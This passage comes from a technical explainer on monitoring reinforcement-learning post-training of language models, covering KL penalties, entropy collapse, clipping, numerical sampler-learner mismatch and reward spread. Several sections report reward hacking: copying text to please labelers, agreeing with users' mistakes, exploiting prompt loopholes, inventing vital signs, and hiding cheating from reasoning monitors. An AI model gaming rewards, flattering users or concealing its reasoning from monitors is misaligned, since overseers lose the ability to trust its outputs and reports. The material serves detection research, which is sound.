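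| Exploit goes from one in a million to 100% of responses | 13.8 | 0.028 |
| Harmless word choice shifts from 50:50 to 60:40 at every token | 10.1 | 0.020 |

The exploit figures are minimum KL increases, and other changes in a real run would add to them. A few nats from an exploit can therefore be hard to detect among many nats from ordinary learning. KL depends on how unusual a behavior was for the starting model, which has little to do with how harmful it is. Gao and colleagues also noted that a small but well-targeted change could substantially alter behavior while adding little KL.

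Ziegler and colleagues saw a similar problem in their summarization experiments, despite the penalty. The starting model sometimes copied sentences from the source, and labelers rewarded this because copied sentences were usually accurate and easy to check. After training, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% of the time on news articles. Ziegler and colleagues took this as a sign that the labels did not capture the quality they wanted.

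A bug in the same project produced a more extreme case. It reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training pushed the model toward the worst-rated text while keeping it close to natural language. The model learned to write sexually explicit continuations of innocent prompts. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. Reference KL might well have looked normal, since training still favored fluent text.

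*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) shows that reward hacking can spread even when the KL penalty works as intended. The researchers gave a language model trivia questions along with a user's mistaken answer. The model agreed with the mistake only 3.1% of the time, but the judge that supplied the reward favored agreement. They then calculated the policy that maximizes this reward minus a KL penalty with a weight of 0.25. That policy agreed with the mistake 37.7% of the time. If the shift were the same on every question, the KL divergence from the starting model would be only 0.67 nats per answer.

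### Per-token and per-response figures

As with the update KL, the value depends on whether a program sums or averages, in this case over tokens. Lambert's example code sums. Marchenko and colleagues' successful run ended with a KL of 0.084, which would be 42 nats over a 500-token response if it were a per-token average, but a very small change if it were a per-response total. A log should therefore include the unit and the average response length.

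Mixing per-token and per-response KL can also disable the penalty. If a developer sets Ziegler and colleagues' controller to a target of 6 nats per response but feeds it per-token values of about 0.009, the policy appears far too close to the reference, and the controller cuts β by 2% at every update. After 100 updates, only 13% of the original penalty remains. If the target were per token and the readings per response, β would instead grow about sevenfold over the same period.

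Changes in response length affect total KL and average KL per token differently. If responses grow from 500 to 1,000 tokens and the KL per token stays the same, the total doubles. But if the only change is an exploit that adds 4.6 nats per response, doubling the length halves the per-token average. A developer who sees only the average could mistake this for a return towards the starting model.

### How researchers find reward hacking

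Researchers who study reward hacking generally look for it more directly, for example by scoring the model on a version of the task without the loophole. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with a deliberate loophole in the prompts. The measured reward reached about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps. On the version without the loophole, the score peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to zero after two.

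This happened despite a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001. Even if the program summed KL over the response, an exploit that raised KL by 4.6 nats would reduce the reward by less than 0.005, far less than it could gain.

Deng and colleagues also compared the main direction of the weight changes at steps 20 and 80. In a clean run the similarity was about 0.8 on average, where 1 means the same direction, and in the hacking run it was about 0.2 lower. This suggests that the direction of change carries information that its size does not, but they did not compare this measure with KL or entropy. The hacking was well under way by step 80, so the result does not show that the measure gives an early warning.

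Another approach is to examine the reward model's internal representation of each response. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, found that hacked responses were outliers there relative to the responses of the model before reinforcement learning. They track the share of responses that fall outside the normal range and suggest stopping training when it rises. Like reference KL, this measures distance from the starting model, but in a space the reward model learned from human preferences, so a change in wording that does not affect quality should add less to the distance.

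Reading the outputs can reveal faults that the training reward does not reflect. In a second experiment, Dandapanthula and colleagues trained a model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. They had already revised the judge using eight labeled notes from the starting model. The judge's completeness score rose during training, but a separate AI reviewer found that the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs also rose, from 1.6% to 19.8%. That increase alone requires a KL of only about 0.33 nats per note. When they instead revised the judge using notes chosen to expose its likely errors, the share fell to 1.0%.

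Wang and colleagues' survey also covers monitors that read a model's written reasoning. In coding tasks, these caught more reward hacking than monitors that saw only the model's actions. But when developers made the monitor part of the training reward, models could learn to keep cheating without revealing it in their reasoning. Reference KL has a similar weakness when used as a penalty, because training then favors exploits that add little KL. The survey lists KL tracking as a way to detect large overall shifts, with other methods for specific exploits. Researchers could measure how much KL adds by training matched models with and without a loophole and recording which signals change before the score on the loophole-free task falls.

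## Entropy and sampler mismatch in training on checkable answers

Many language models learn from problems whose answers a program can check, such as math questions with known answers or coding tasks with unit tests. A correct answer usually gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The most common algorithms are GRPO and its variants. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and the advantage of each answer is its reward minus the group's average reward. The original GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation.

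Training on checkable answers made entropy a central concern, because training can't compare a model's answers if they are all the same. Developers also began to log a new KL, between the probabilities computed by the program that generates the answers and those computed by the program that trains on them. GRPO has no value function and therefore no explained variance, so people watch the spread of rewards within each group of answers instead.

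### Why entropy falls

Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derived a rule for how one update changes entropy:

change in entropy ≈ −η × Cov(ln π(a|s), A(s, a)).

Here η is the step size, A is the advantage, and the covariance is taken over actions sampled from the policy. If the actions the model already favors also tend to have higher advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. This version of the rule applies to the natural policy gradient, which measures step size by KL. For an ordinary policy gradient, the rule also weights each advantage by the action's probability.

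Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, so its entropy is 0.50. If the likelier answer is correct, the average reward is 0.8 and the advantages are 0.2 and −0.8. The covariance is 0.22, so entropy falls. If the rarer answer is correct, the advantages are −0.2 and 0.8, the covariance is −0.22, and entropy rises. Shifting five percentage points of probability to the correct answer would take entropy to 0.42 in the first case and 0.56 in the second. As training continues in the second case, entropy peaks at 0.69 when the answers are equally likely, then falls as the correct one becomes more likely.

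Pretrained models tend to be right more often when they are confident, so the covariance is usually positive. Rewarding rare correct answers can raise entropy, but this seldom happens because training can only reward answers that the model has sampled. An answer with a probability of 1% is missing from 92% of groups of eight samples.

Cui and colleagues also fitted a formula linking entropy H to the score on test questions:

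score = −a × e^H + b,

with a and b fitted for each model and task. The score reaches its ceiling, b − a, when entropy is zero. According to this formula, a run that starts at 0.5 nats has already made 84% of its possible gain when entropy reaches 0.1. Cui and colleagues concluded that training trades entropy for performance and stalls when the entropy runs out.

The formula describes runs in which nobody tries to control entropy, so it does not prove that better scores require lower entropy. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) compared several algorithms on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps. GRPO lost nearly 90% of its entropy, and methods that kept more entropy generally scored higher, particularly on AppWorld. Entropy mattered over the whole run; runs whose entropy differed only in the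 last steps performed about equally well.

Low entropy also made later training harder, which a model's final score would not show. When Petrenko and colleagues trained models on one of the two tasks and then on the other, the GRPO models did poorly on the second, while models that had kept more entropy continued to learn.

### Clipping and rounding

Entropy can fall even when there is nothing to learn. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models trained with random rewards and the usual symmetric clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2.

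This happens because the upper limit mostly affects rare tokens. A token with a probability above 83% cannot become 20% more likely, so it never reaches the limit, but a token at 1% reaches it at 1.2%. Clipping at the upper limit therefore restricts the growth of rare tokens, which lowers entropy, while clipping at the lower limit restricts their decline, which raises it. In a controlled test of a single update, the upper limit's effect was about three times as large as the lower limit's.

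This bias depends on how unevenly a language model spreads probability across tokens. At the start of one run, 78% of positions had a token with a probability of at least 0.9, and after 360 steps this had risen to 92%. When Park and colleagues started from an untrained network, which gives tokens nearly equal probabilities, entropy stayed roughly constant.

A common remedy is to raise the upper limit. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, allows ratios from 0.8 to 1.28. Park and colleagues removed the upper limit for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The share of mathematics problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 53.5% to 58.5%, while its average success rate only went from 38.0% to 38.2%. The gain in problems solved at least once is promising but not certain, because each setting had three runs and the standard deviation was almost 3 points. In a sweep of 15 clipping settings on a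 smaller model, entropy was strongly correlated with solving a problem at least once, but not clearly with average accuracy. A developer who tracks only average accuracy could therefore miss a drop in the share of problems the model can solve at least once when entropy falls.

Rounding can have a similar effect. Most language models train in BF16, a 16-bit number format with a wide range but little precision. Petrenko and colleagues found that common training software rounds log-probabilities to BF16 before it calculates the ratios for clipping. Between −4 and −8, BF16 can only store values 0.031 apart, so rounding two log-probabilities can change the ratio by about 3%. On average the error makes ratios too high, so tokens reach the upper limit more often and the lower limit less often, much as they would with a clipping range biased against rare tokens.

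The researchers kept the log-probabilities in full precision and switched training to FP16, a 16-bit format with more precision but a narrower range than BF16. Entropy then rose rapidly with DAPO on AppWorld, where it had previously collapsed. Some collapses that people blamed on an algorithm may therefore have been caused by rounding errors.

Rapidly rising entropy is also a problem, so Petrenko and colleagues added controllers that use the entropy at the start of training as a target. One adjusts DAPO's upper clipping allowance, which starts at 0.28, multiplying it by 1.05 when entropy is below the target and by 0.95 when it is above, while keeping it between 0.2 and 0.32. Another adjusts the advantages to favor rare tokens. As with a KL controller, the controller's setting is then more informative than the entropy curve, because the controller pushes entropy toward the target.

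### Why the sampler and the learner disagree

Large training systems generate rollouts with a fast inference engine, then use a separate training framework to recompute the probability of every token and calculate the update. Even with identical weights, the two programs compute slightly different probabilities because they add the same numbers in different orders, and rounding makes the result depend on the order. In BF16, for example, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, because 257 rounds down to 256 each time, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Programs usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which reduces these errors but does not eliminate them.

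The sampler-learner KL measures this disagreement. If the sampler keeps generating while the learner updates, its weights fall a few steps behind, and the KL also includes that gap. Measuring the KL before the first update isolates the numerical part. Fireworks AI's *RFT parameters reference* notes that a small value is normal even with fresh rollouts, and that this KL does not measure distance from the base model.

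Thinking Machines' *RL Hyperparameters*, a guide to the company's training service Tinker, gives 0.01 as a rough threshold for the sampler-learner KL, below which training is stable in the company's experience. Tinker logs this KL with two estimators, k1 and k2. At a KL of 0.01, the probabilities that the sampler and learner assign to a token typically differ by around 15%.

That was the guidance in December 2025. The company's newer *Tutorial 402*, as it stood in November 2026, covers the reference KL but gives no threshold for the sampler-learner KL and does not withdraw the earlier figure. The 0.01 threshold therefore still rests on one company's experience, and runs above it will not necessarily fail.

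Compressing the sampler's model to save memory can make the gap much larger. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports a KL of 7.61 nats per token after storing a Qwen model's attention cache, its record of earlier tokens, in an 8-bit format. Reducing another model's weights to 4 bits gave a KL of 6.86. Verma's limit was 0.05. Generation was also 3% slower with the compressed cache and about 5% slower with the compressed weights.

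These KLs are surprisingly high. A KL of 7.61 means that a typical token is about 2,000 times as likely under one version as under the other, yet Verma also cites reports that models with 8-bit caches keep about 97% of their accuracy. A program that matches log-probabilities to the wrong tokens can produce equally high KLs, so a developer who sees a KL near 7 should check for this error before blaming compression.

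Verma's results are easier to believe for a third model, a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. With 4-bit weights, its KL was 0.39, and 31% of tokens went to a different first-choice subnetwork, even though Verma had not compressed the part that chooses subnetworks. In a further test of the model, 18.6% of probability ratios were outside 0.8 to 1.2, so clipping could affect those tokens before the learner was updated.

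### Long tasks with many turns

The survey *Deep Research* (2025) notes that PPO and GRPO are stable on single-turn tasks but often become unstable on multi-turn ones. Entropy collapse is one symptom. Long tasks also create new kinds of mismatch. According to *RTPO* (2026), programs typically shorten or summarize the conversation while generating, then recompute the probabilities on the full history. The sampler and the learner therefore compute probabilities from different text, and changing the number format can't fix this mismatch.

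In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to do tasks in a computer terminal, with up to 64 tool calls per attempt. Runs often collapsed after 300 steps. Computing the model's final layer in 32-bit precision reduced the sampler-learner mismatch, and larger groups made early versions less prone to collapse. Their algorithm, DPPO, also ignores tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the sampler and the learner.

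Ivison and colleagues were surprised to find that the sandboxes, the isolated computers in which the agents work, could matter just as much. Making them more reliable could turn a collapse at 300 steps into smooth training to 1,000. When a sandbox fails, a good attempt can earn a reward of 0, and the update then discourages whatever the agent did. Entropy and KL may eventually change, but neither would identify the sandbox as the cause. The researchers made several changes, so their results do not show how many of the collapses came from numerical mismatch.

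### The spread of rewards within a group

If every answer in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. With a pass rate p and n independent attempts per group, this happens with probability pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Pass rate on a question | All 8 attempts agree | All 32 attempts agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | almost never |
| 80% | 17% | 0.1% |
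| 95% | 66% | 19% |
| 99% | 92% | 72% |

The figures are the same for a pass rate of 5% as for 95%, so a low spread can mean that the questions are too easy or too hard. The average reward usually shows which. But if a model always solves half of its questions and never solves the other half, the average reward and the standard deviation over the whole batch are both 0.5. These values look ideal, even though all the answers in each group get the same reward. Programs should therefore calculate the spread within each group before averaging.

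Many programs discard unanimous groups and generate more until the batch is full. This keeps those groups from diluting updates, but it can make the logged spread look healthy even when most questions have become useless for training. Ivison and colleagues found that in roughly 40% of cases every attempt at a task failed. With an easier dataset, so many groups were fully solved that filling a batch took up to seven times the minimum number of rollouts. The share of groups discarded is therefore worth logging too.

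Reward spread can also help test whether entropy is causing a failure. *Turn-PPO* (2025) reports that GRPO collapsed abruptly on multi-turn tasks. The standard deviation of rewards during training suggested that entropy collapse, which was suspected at first, was not the main cause, and the paper points instead to noisy advantage estimates, among other problems. It turns to PPO, which has a value function, so explained variance can be monitored again in methods like this one.

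Entropy and reward spread often fall together but measure different things. A model can phrase the same wrong answer in many ways, which gives high entropy and no spread in reward. It can also be almost certain of every token except one that decides whether the answer is right, which gives low entropy and a wide spread in reward.

### Debugging a search agent

Verma describes five versions of an agent that answers questions by searching for information, built on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. In the first version, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The attempts in each group became more alike, their rewards stopped differing, and learning stalled. The program kept running without errors, and Verma warns that the reward in such a run can still look fine.

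The next two versions added an entropy bonus. A small bonus did not stop entropy from collapsing, while a large one rewarded randomness more than good answers, and the model's text became incoherent. No fixed bonus worked throughout, because the pressure on entropy changed during training. The fourth version raised the upper clipping limit, which delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

The fifth version added Clip-Cov, a method from Cui and colleagues that applies their covariance rule to individual tokens. For each token, the program multiplies how far its probability is above average by how far its advantage is above average. Tokens with a large product lower entropy the most. Clip-Cov removes a small share of these tokens, here 0.02%, from the update and trains on the rest as usual. It therefore acts on the few choices where the model is becoming overconfident, whereas an entropy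 bonus rewards randomness everywhere.

With Clip-Cov, the swings in entropy shrank and it appeared to settle at 0.73. By step 750 it was drifting towards 0.64, and Verma withdrew an earlier claim that it had reached an equilibrium. Accuracy on two sets of questions rose by 8.4 and 5.6 percentage points between steps 500 and 750, so the slow decline in entropy did no obvious harm. Verma's chart uses logged values only at certain points and interpolates between them, so it cannot show the exact size or timing of the swings.

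The case illustrates well how to work from a symptom to a cause, but it is weaker evidence for Clip-Cov itself because the fifth version also kept the higher clipping limit. In a comparison run without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed up but accuracy zigzagged, which suggests that Clip-Cov did more than preserve randomness. In another run, Clip-Cov did not prevent answer length from collapsing late in the run.

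### How much warning entropy gives

Verma claims that most failed runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks, and calls entropy the most predictive of them. Verma suggests an alarm when entropy stays below 0.10 for about 10 steps. This claim rests on one author's runs, and Verma does not report how often the same signs appeared in successful runs.

It is hard to know what an alarm means without knowing how often it goes off in healthy runs. Suppose 20 of 100 runs collapse, and an alarm catches 18 of them but also goes off in 24 of the 80 healthy runs. Only 18 of the 42 alarms, or 43%, would be right, however early they came. False alarms do more harm when software acts on them automatically. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes diagnostics that make such automatic control possible and have been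 part of Hugging Face's TRL training library since January 2026.

The search agent does not settle the question. If its entropy fell at a steady rate, the first version would have crossed 0.10 at around step 186, but Verma does not report a later break in the reward, so the warning time can't be calculated. In a different series of failed runs, the number of turns the agent took per question jumped about 15 steps before the reward fell. That warning was useful, but it came from the agent's behavior rather than its entropy, and it was shorter than 30 steps.

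A fixed threshold is also hard to transfer between runs. The fifth version used the same base model as the first and a similar task, but its entropy stayed at more than three times the first version's starting level. It could have fallen 84% from there before setting off an alarm at 0.10. Verma also lists runs of another model in which low entropy accompanied useful learning, so the same alarm could have stopped a good run. Verma presents the thresholds as starting points and advises people to measure their own.

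Comparing entropy with its own starting level, as Petrenko and colleagues' controllers do, avoids part of this problem. By that measure, the first search agent lost 63% of its entropy. But the average may still not show where the loss occurred. An average of 0.188 could mean that one token in ten has an entropy of 1.88 and the rest have none. If the average halves, the model may have half as many uncertain tokens, or the same number with fewer options at each. Logging the share of high-entropy tokens alongside the average would distinguish the two.
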